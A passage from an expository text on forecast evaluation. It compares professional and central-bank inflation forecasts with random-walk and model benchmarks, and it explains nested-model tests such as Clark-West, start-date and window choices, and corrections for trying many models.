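and lower is better. If every expert says 2% and inflation is 4%, the score is 2. If half say 1% and half say 3%, it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Spreading out the forecasts helps when the outcome is far away, and the experts' forecasts were too close together. From two quarters after the current one, the last 20 quarters of inflation scored significantly better, at about 1.10 against 1.26. But each expert had given a best guess, and agreement among best guesses doesn't mean that the experts felt certain. When Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir gave the median forecast a spread based on its past errors, its score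 improved to about 1.14, which removed most of the gap.

### Knowledge of the current quarter

The professionals' clearest advantage was in the current quarter, and arithmetic explains some of it. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir measured quarterly inflation by comparing the average price level in one quarter with the average in the quarter before. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the price changes in the three months of the quarter, and Δ₋₁ and Δ₀ those in the last two months of the previous one, then inflation is approximately

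⅓ Δ₋₁ + ⅔ Δ₀ + Δ₁ + ⅔ Δ₂ + ⅓ Δ₃

Price changes from before the quarter began carry a third of the total weight. The professionals answer around the middle of the quarter, when they know those changes and may also know Δ₁, which would bring the known share to two thirds. The no-change forecasts used only complete quarters, so part of the professionals' apparent expertise comes from having more recent data.

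This advantage can't explain most of the surveys' success over a full year. Suppose that quarterly errors are unrelated and equally large, except that the professionals' error for the first quarter is 39% smaller, as in the table. Their RMSE for the four-quarter average is then only about 8% lower, much less than the 25% that Ang and colleagues found. The Livingston economists had no such advantage, because they answered in December before that month's price index was out, while the models they beat used that index.

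### Quick recognition of a new regime

Professionals may also recognize a change in how inflation behaves before a model's estimates reflect it. Inflation became much steadier in the mid-1980s, but a model estimated on data back to the 1950s adjusts only as new observations accumulate, while a forecaster who has read about a change in Federal Reserve policy can adjust at once.

Ang and colleagues tested this by re-estimating the models on only the last ten years of data, so that forecasts after 1995 relied mostly on the calmer period. The models nearly caught up with the surveys. For core consumer prices, the best model had an RMSE of 0.34 points, almost equal to the Livingston survey's 0.33. For all consumer prices, the best model's RMSE was 12% below that of the original ARMA model, compared with 14% for the Survey of Professional Forecasters and 21% for the Livingston survey. These models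 were picked in hindsight, so the comparison favors them. Still, the result suggests that much of the surveys' advantage came from the models' slow adjustment, and Ang and colleagues warned that the advantage might not last.

But forecasters are sometimes slow to recognize a new inflation regime. From 1960 to 1985, when trend inflation moved most, the economists in the Livingston survey did no better than a simple model.

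### A path from current inflation to the long run

A third possibility is that professionals know roughly where inflation will settle. *Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013) compared many methods and found that survey forecasts based on judgment outperformed models, often by a wide margin. It also tested a simple forecast that moves smoothly from the survey's estimate of current-quarter inflation to its long-run expectation. This forecast was competitive with the full survey forecasts and roughly matched or beat the models.

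With a straight path that takes H quarters to reach the long run, the forecast for h quarters ahead is

π̂ₜ₊ₕ = (1 − h/H) × current-quarter estimate + (h/H) × long-run expectation

If inflation is now 5%, the long-run expectation is 2% and H is 4, the forecasts are 4.25%, 3.5%, 2.75% and 2%, which average about 3.1%. A random walk would forecast 5% throughout. The path does not directly use unemployment or any other predictor, so such data seems to tell professionals little that is useful beyond current inflation and the long-run expectation.

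The long-run expectation is useful to a forecaster because it estimates the central bank's inflation goal, even when the bank has not announced one. *The Role of Survey-Based Expectations in Real-Time Forecasting of US Inflation* (Andriantomanga, 2023) reports that from 1992 to mid-2022 the professionals' ten-year expectation averaged 2.56%, while actual consumer price inflation averaged 2.46%. The expectation was far steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points against 2.23 for quarterly inflation.

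Andriantomanga used such expectations as the trend and forecast how far inflation would deviate from it. Combining several of these forecasts reduced the one-quarter-ahead RMSE by 8% to 10% compared with simpler models. But a plain autoregression did better during the financial crisis and the pandemic, since forecasts tied to expectations can mislead when inflation moves far from them.

Central Banking's *Professional long-run inflation forecasts are flawed* describes research at the Chicago Fed by Jonas Fisher, Leonardo Melosi and Sebastian Rast, who found that the long-run expectations anchoring these forecasts overreact to news and have partly predictable errors. Even so, belief in a stable inflation goal explains more of the forecasters' record than their other two advantages do. That belief helps when the central bank keeps inflation near a steady level, as it did after 1985, but helps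 little when the level is moving, as in the 1970s.

### The Federal Reserve's staff

The Federal Reserve's staff prepare a forecast before each policy meeting, with far more resources than a private forecaster has. Christina and David Romer found that in data up to 1991 the staff's inflation forecasts had substantially smaller squared errors than private ones. Atkeson and Ohanian found that the staff's forecasts had no advantage over the random walk after 1984. These findings are compatible because the two tests used different benchmarks and mostly different years. Christopher Sims pointed out that the random walk had done badly in 1979–1983. A comparison that includes those years therefore gives the staff many more chances to beat it.

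The staff have since lost their lead over private forecasters as well. In *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García (2026) compared 318 staff forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters with the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters. From July 1980 to December 2019, the staff's MSE was 1.63 and Blue Chip's was 1.58. The staff did better early on, but Blue Chip has generally done better since the early 2000s. The staff were also more likely to miss a large rise. In one case out of ten, inflation exceeded the staff's forecast by at least 1.61 percentage points, compared with 1.20 for Blue Chip.

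The average of the staff and Blue Chip forecasts had an MSE of 1.54, lower than that of either forecast alone. The formula for averaged forecasts implies that the two typically differed by about half a point. The gain from averaging is small because their errors were mostly the same.

Chudik and Martínez García did not include a random walk. The Federal Reserve publishes its staff's forecasts only after about five years, so outsiders cannot yet check their accuracy over the whole inflation surge.

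### The inflation surge

Montes-Galdón compared the published median forecast of private American forecasters for those years with the forecasts of a neural network that estimates trend inflation. The network was much closer to the outcome while inflation was rising, but the professionals anticipated the fall better. Forecasters who expect inflation to return to the target would produce this pattern.

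Coroneo compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with a random walk, which repeats the latest inflation rate available before the Bank publishes, and with an autoregression estimated on the last 60 observations. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | Bank, 2014–2018 | Random walk, 2014–2018 | Autoregression, 2014–2018 | Bank, 2019–2023 | Random walk, 2019–2023 | Autoregression, 2019–2023 |
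|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

Four quarters ahead, the Bank's errors nearly tripled between the two periods but remained 23% below the random walk's. At two and three years ahead, the Bank had lost its advantage over the autoregression. Its worst four-quarter forecast was 7.35 points too low, compared with 8.56 points for the random walk's. The Bank also overshot at least once, when it forecast 13.1% inflation for the last quarter of 2022 one quarter ahead and the actual rate was 10.76%.

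In 2019–2023, the Bank beat the random walk significantly at every horizon when measured by absolute errors, but the evidence is weaker with squared errors, which give large misses more weight. Each period has only 20 quarters, and most of the forecast windows overlap at the longer horizons.

The Bank's forecasts also reflect its inflation target and an assumption about interest rates. Its longer forecasts stay close to the 2% target, and forecasting 4% inflation in two years' time would amount to announcing that it planned to miss the target. The Bank assumes that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, and in recent years markets expected lower rates than the Bank later set. This can't explain the forecasts that were too low, because higher rates than assumed should have made inflation lower than forecast.

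Coroneo compared the Bank's forecasts with those of about 30 professional forecasters surveyed by the British Treasury, using one forecast a year from 2004 to 2023, and found almost no significant differences in accuracy. One exception was forecasts four quarters ahead, where the Bank did better under a score that penalizes forecasts for being too high. The Bank and the professionals may have made similar errors because they relied on similar judgment, or because they all assumed the interest rates that markets expected.

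### Surveys of expected stock returns

Surveys of stock returns have a much worse record. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer studied six measures of investors' expectations between 1963 and 2011. The measures agreed closely with one another, so they captured real beliefs. But investors were most optimistic after the market had risen and when prices were high. Dividend-price ratios and similar predictors pointed to low returns at those times and, if anything, lower returns tended to follow optimism.

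Finance chiefs of large companies also misjudge the market, though they know more about business than most investors. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked them for a range with an 80% chance of containing the return on the S&P 500. The return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. This shows overconfidence, which is a separate fault from a poor central forecast, but an investor who trusted such narrow ranges would bet far too much on them.

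Professionals forecasting stock returns lack most of the advantages they have with inflation. When a survey closes, part of the current quarter's inflation has already happened, while next year's stock return depends on news that has not yet arrived. Central banks steer inflation towards a target, but no institution does this for stock returns. Even with more than a century of data, the average equity premium remains uncertain by several percentage points. Investors who trade on a forecast of high returns also remove much of the extra return.

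Extrapolation, the habit of expecting more of what has just happened, also has opposite effects on the two forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows the long-run average and adds a fraction c of the latest deviation from it. If ρ is the correlation between the latest value and the one to be forecast, the out-of-sample R² against the average is

2cρ − c²

For American consumer prices from 1952 to 2002, Ang and colleagues report a correlation ρ of 0.78 between quarterly inflation rates a year apart. With c = 0.2, the forecaster gains 27%. For annual stock returns, ρ is close to zero, so the same approach loses 4%. Consumers who expect recent inflation to continue can therefore forecast reasonably well, while investors who expect recent stock returns to continue do worse than the historical average.

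## Choosing the benchmark and the test

In the 1970s economists built models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and trade. The models fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on the dollar's exchange rate with the mark, the yen, the pound and a weighted average of currencies. The benchmark was a random walk without drift. No model beat it consistently at horizons of one to twelve months. Economists have since judged new exchange-rate models by whether they beat a random walk.

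Meese and Rogoff re-estimated each model every month from November 1976 to June 1981. The models needed future values of money supplies, interest rates and other predictors to forecast exchange rates, and Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual values, which no forecaster could have known. The random walk was still more accurate, so the difficulty of forecasting the predictors can't explain the models' failure. It also did best when the test began two years later or ended seven months earlier. However, the test covers fewer than five separate twelve-month periods, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

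The random walk was not a good forecast. Its RMSE for the yen twelve months ahead was 18.3%, and Meese and Rogoff wrote that it "does not predict well". Comparing a model with a benchmark shows only their relative accuracy.

### One forecast, several verdicts

Stock and Watson built an index of 85 measures of economic activity, which the Chicago Fed has published in a similar form since 2001. The index forecast inflation better than an autoregression did, even after 1984, but it did worse than the random walk in Atkeson and Ohanian's test, which covered nearly the same years.

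Both results can be true. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts of consumer price inflation four quarters ahead, calculated from figures that Stock and Watson published for 1985–1992 and 1993–2000.

| Forecast | RMSE in percentage points, 1985–2000 |
|---|---|
| UC-SV | 1.09 |
| Atkeson-Ohanian | 1.12 |
| Activity index | 1.15 |
| Autoregression | 1.21 |

A researcher can report a 5% gain for the activity index by comparing it with the autoregression, but the same index shows a 3% loss against the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. Stock and Watson warn that an apparently good result can come from "a large denominator, not a small numerator". They give this explanation for why Jonathan Wright's forecasts for 1987–2003, which averaged many models, seemed to do very well against a simple autoregression.

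The random walk can also be a weak benchmark. In 2010 Yu-chin Chen, Kenneth Rogoff and Barbara Rossi reported that the exchange rates of commodity exporters predict commodity prices. They used a random walk, a random walk with drift and an autoregression as benchmarks. Vinaimont (2023) objected that commodity prices follow an autoregression, so a model could beat either random walk without help from exchange rates. After Vinaimont dropped those two benchmarks and corrected a programming error, only one of thirteen significant out-of-sample results remained, and it depended on the choice of test statistic.

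### Candidates for inflation and stock returns

A benchmark is useful if it is the best simple forecast someone could have chosen at the time. The next table lists the main candidates.

| Benchmark | What a win against it shows | When it is too easy to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation in the latest quarter | The model filters out some quarterly noise | When inflation is noisy around a steady trend, as after 1984 |
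| Inflation over the last four quarters | The model improves on the usual no-change forecast | When the trend moves quickly, as in the 1970s |
| UC-SV | The predictors add something to past inflation | When inflation is returning to normal after a surge |
| Constant 2% | The model can tell when inflation will miss the target | When the central bank isn't keeping inflation near 2% |
| Path from current inflation to the surveys' long-run expectation | The model adds something to what professionals know | When long-run expectations lag behind the trend |
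| Historical average of the equity premium | The predictor helps to show when the premium is high | When the record behind the average is short |
| Rolling average of the equity premium | The model does more than follow slow changes in the premium | When the window is short |
| Zero equity premium | The model beats the assumption that stocks earn no more than bills | Nearly always |

Which of the two versions of the random walk for inflation is more accurate depends on the period. With the variances of the trend-and-noise model for 1984–2004, the latest quarter's rate should have an RMSE 26% above that of the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. With the same variances, the best weighted average of past inflation, without any other predictor, would have an out-of-sample R² of 41% against the latest quarter's rate. With the variances for 1960–1983, the latest quarter's rate should have an RMSE 8% below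 that of the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast.

Zero change is a sensible benchmark for exchange rates. Meese and Rogoff also tried adding the average past change, which made the forecasts much worse for the yen and the weighted average of currencies. For stocks, a forecast of zero is too weak a benchmark. If the true premium is 4.85% a year and the standard deviation is 17.79%, a long historical average has an out-of-sample R² of about 7% against a forecast of zero. A model with a useless predictor would get most of this gain from its constant.

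Short rolling averages have a similar problem. If the true premium is constant, a ten-year average adds a tenth of the variance of returns to the squared error, while a hundred-year average adds a hundredth. The hundred-year average therefore has an R² of 8% when the ten-year average is the benchmark. A rolling average is useful mainly as an extra benchmark when a researcher suspects that the premium has shifted.

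### The 2% forecast

Diron and Mojon (2008), in *Are inflation targets good inflation forecasts?*, tested forecasting that inflation will equal the central bank's target. Their tests cover eight economies with announced targets, starting roughly two years or more after each central bank first announced one and ending in December 2007. They split the British test in two because the target moved to a different price index in December 2003. Their random-walk forecast is inflation over the past year. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points. The target forecast has the same RMSE at both horizons because it never changes.

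| Economy and target used | Target | Random walk, one year ahead | Random walk, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 1.9% | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Australia, 2.5% | 1.51 | 1.97 | 2.41 |
| Canada, 2% | 0.86 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| New Zealand, 2% | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| Norway, 2.5% | 1.23 | 1.95 | 1.54 |
| Sweden, 2% | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Switzerland, 1% | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| United Kingdom to 2003, 2.5% | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
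| United Kingdom from 2004, 2% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The target beat the random walk in six of the eight economies one year ahead. Two years ahead, it did so everywhere except Britain before 2004. The test still involves some hindsight, because Diron and Mojon used 2% for New Zealand from 1995 onwards, the midpoint of a range that they date to 2003.

The United States had no announced target, so for core PCE inflation they tried constant forecasts of 2% and 1.5%, starting in 1995, a date they call arbitrary. The 2% forecast had an RMSE of 0.38 both one and two years ahead, compared with 0.36 and 0.45 for the random walk.

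The result depended heavily on the choice of constant, and a forecaster in 1995 could easily have picked 1.5% or 3%. For the 1.5% forecast, Diron and Mojon report an RMSE of 0.40 and a mean absolute error of 0.49. One of these figures must be wrong, because an RMSE cannot be smaller than the mean absolute error over the same forecasts. If the 0.49 is right, the RMSE was at least 0.49, and the 1.5% forecast was less accurate than the random walk at both horizons.

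Since the Federal Reserve announced its 2% target in 2012, forecasters have been able to use the target as a forecast without hindsight. It did badly when inflation surged. Barlevy, Fisher and Tysinger (2021) report in *Are long-run inflation expectations well anchored?* that in June 2021 most of the Fed's policymakers expected inflation to be near 2% in 2022 and 2023. But the target was a better forecast than the random walk once inflation peaked, as it did in the euro area in October 2022. A study that covers the surge should therefore report both benchmarks.

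### The Diebold-Mariano test and nested models

Once the benchmark is fixed, the researcher has to judge whether a difference in accuracy could be luck. The usual tool is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each forecast, calculate

d = (benchmark's error)² − (model's error)²

The next step is to divide the average of d by its standard error. If the result is above 1.645, the model is significantly more accurate at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If the forecasts overlap, the standard error has to allow for the overlap.

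The test works well for forecasts from separate sources, such as a survey and a random walk. It can mislead when the models are nested, as a predictive regression and the historical average are. If the predictor is useless, estimation error raises the larger model's expected MSE, so the average of d tends to be negative, but the test assumes it is centered on zero. The standard error is also unreliable, because with enough data the estimated slope approaches zero and the two forecasts become the same.

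The test therefore almost never favors the larger model. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, simulated 48 settings in which the extra predictors were useless. A test at the 10% level should reject the benchmark in 10% of the simulated histories, but in the typical setting this one did so in less than 1%. A test this strict will also miss many useful predictors.

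### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West correct the comparison by removing the noise that the larger model adds. Let e be the benchmark's error and g the model's forecast minus the benchmark's. The model's error is then e − g, so

d = e² − (e − g)² = 2eg − g²

If the predictor is useless, the benchmark's errors are unrelated to g, and 2eg averages about zero. That leaves −g², which is never positive. Clark and West add g² back to each d and test whether the adjusted average is above zero.

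Take a benchmark with an MSE of 4.00, a model with an MSE of 4.20, and a mean squared gap between their forecasts of 0.35. The adjusted difference is

4.00 − (4.20 − 0.35) = +0.15

The model's forecasts were worse, with an out-of-sample R² of −5%, but the adjusted difference is positive and will be significant with enough forecasts. If the gap between the two forecasts is unrelated to the size of the benchmark's errors, the test needs about 670 forecasts, or 56 years of monthly data, to reach the 5% level.

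In the 48 simulated settings, the adjusted test at the 10% level rejected a true benchmark between 5% and 10% of the time, typically about 8%. Clark and West have no formal proof that the usual critical values of 1.282 (for 10%) and 1.645 (for 5%) always work. For forecasts several periods ahead in small samples, they found that bootstrapped critical values were distinctly better. Annual inflation forecasts over twenty or thirty years are one such case.

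### Whether a predictor matters and whether the forecast is better

How can a model pass the test and still forecast worse? The adjusted difference equals the average of 2eg, which is positive if the model tends to depart from the benchmark in the right direction. A departure in the right direction can still be much too large. Suppose a forecaster moves only a fraction w of the way from the benchmark to the model. In the example, the MSE becomes

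4.00 − 0.15w + 0.35w²

With w = 1 this equals the model's 4.20. The lowest value is 3.984, at w = 0.21, so the model's departures from the benchmark were nearly five times too large. To improve on the benchmark, the forecaster would have needed to know roughly what weight to use, and the gain would have been at most 0.4%.

Rogoff and Stavrakeva (2008), in *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting*, found that overlooking this distinction had misled exchange-rate researchers. They re-examined three prominent papers that reported beating the random walk. In some cases the Clark-West test was highly significant, but a bootstrapped Diebold-Mariano test showed no significant gain in accuracy. Combining the model with the random walk could help in such cases, but they found the weight hard to choose in advance. Welch and Goyal likewise note that a model can have a higher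 RMSE than the historical average and still be significant, because the tests they use ultimately test whether the slope is zero.

Someone who wants to know whether unemployment affects future inflation can use the Clark-West test, or an in-sample test, which usually has more power. But a forecaster has to account for estimation error, because it makes the published forecast less accurate.

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, designed a test for this second purpose. They compare forecasts as a forecaster would make them, including the errors in the estimated coefficients. If two methods are equally accurate in this sense, the accuracy gained from the predictor exactly offsets the accuracy lost by estimating its slope. The test also works for nested models.

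Their framework can also help to predict which forecast will be more accurate at a given future date. The forecaster regresses d on something known when the forecast was made, and then uses the model only when the predicted d is positive. Suppose that, for a Phillips curve and a random walk, this regression gives

predicted d = −0.3 + 0.2 × (distance of unemployment from the NAIRU)

The predicted d is −0.2 when unemployment is half a point from the NAIRU, which favors the random walk, and +0.3 when it is three points away, which favors the Phillips curve. A forecaster could then use Stock and Watson's finding about large unemployment gaps to choose between the two models, provided the gap was measured with data available at the time.

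The approach needs a lot of data. McCracken's (2020) *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, which shares its title with Giacomini and White's paper, shows that two forecasts are very unlikely to be exactly equally accurate in this conditional sense. The test also typically has low power, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the two forecasts are equally good.

### Start dates and estimation windows

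A researcher who replays history to test a forecast must choose the first forecast date, and theory rarely implies one. Suppose a researcher has sixty years of forecasts from a useless predictor and runs a 5% test on all sixty years, on the last thirty and on the last fifteen. Even if each test has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, at least one will be significant about 11% of the time. Trying more start dates raises that chance further.

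Adding one year to the test period can change the result. William Gavin and Kevin Kliesen found that forecasts from an activity factor beat both an autoregression and the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast over 1983–2007, with relative RMSEs between 0.88 and 0.95. This conflicts with the results of most tests that start a year or two later. Stock and Watson suspect that including 1983 is one reason, though using monthly data may be another.

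The length of the estimation window raises the same problem. Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, point out that a researcher who tries several windows and reports the best one is searching for a significant result. Choosing one window in advance avoids this, but the test may miss a real relation if the choice is unlucky. They recommend testing a wide range of windows together, with critical values that account for the search.

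A simpler safeguard is to report results for several start dates. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* does this for the equity premium, and its preferred method's one-month-ahead forecasts beat the historical average for every start date tried. Rogoff and Stavrakeva did the same for the exchange-rate models and found that even in the results that had survived their other checks, the model was more accurate than the random walk in some years and less accurate in others.

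If a model's performance changes over time, its average performance may not describe any part of the period well. For this case, Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed a test that calculates the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a moving window of, for example, ten years. They compare the largest value with a higher critical value than usual, because a useless model can do well in some windows by chance. Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan applied a related test, for a single reversal in performance, to inflation forecasts made with real-time data, and found that the predictive ability of Phillips curves fell sharply after 1984. Clark and McCracken had been more cautious about the same decline, and Stock and Watson wrote that reconciling the two results would take more work.

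### Many models

On average, one useless predictor in twenty passes a 5% test. With ten independent useless predictors, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To bring that chance back to 5%, the researcher has to raise the critical value for the largest of the ten t-statistics from 1.645 to 2.57. For 46 predictors, the number that Goyal, Welch and Zafirov collected, the critical value is about 3.06.

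These values are too strict if the predictors resemble one another, as most measures of economic activity do, because ten similar predictors give fewer than ten separate chances of a lucky result. Hubrich and West, in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, test a small group of models against a benchmark all at once. They apply the Clark-West adjustment to each model and then test whether the largest t-statistic is significant. For large groups, researchers often use Halbert White's "reality check", which uses a bootstrap to estimate how good the best of many useless models would look.

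No correction can account for models that the researcher tried but did not report, or for models that other people tried on the same data.

### A checklist for a fair contest

1. Choose the price index or return, the horizon, the start date and the estimation window before looking at any results.
2. Use the strongest simple benchmark that a forecaster could have picked at the time, and report at least one other.
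3. Give the model only the data that forecasters had on each date, including for the choice of predictors and settings.
4. Report the plain ratio of MSEs or RMSEs next to any significance test.
5. Use the Clark-West test to judge whether a predictor matters, and a direct comparison of accuracy to choose a forecast.
6. Count the separate periods, so that sixty overlapping four-quarter forecasts count as about fifteen.
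7. Plot the running difference in squared errors, and check whether one episode produced the whole gain.
8. State how many models and versions you tried, and adjust the critical value for them.
9. Keep the chosen model unchanged and score it again on data that arrive later.
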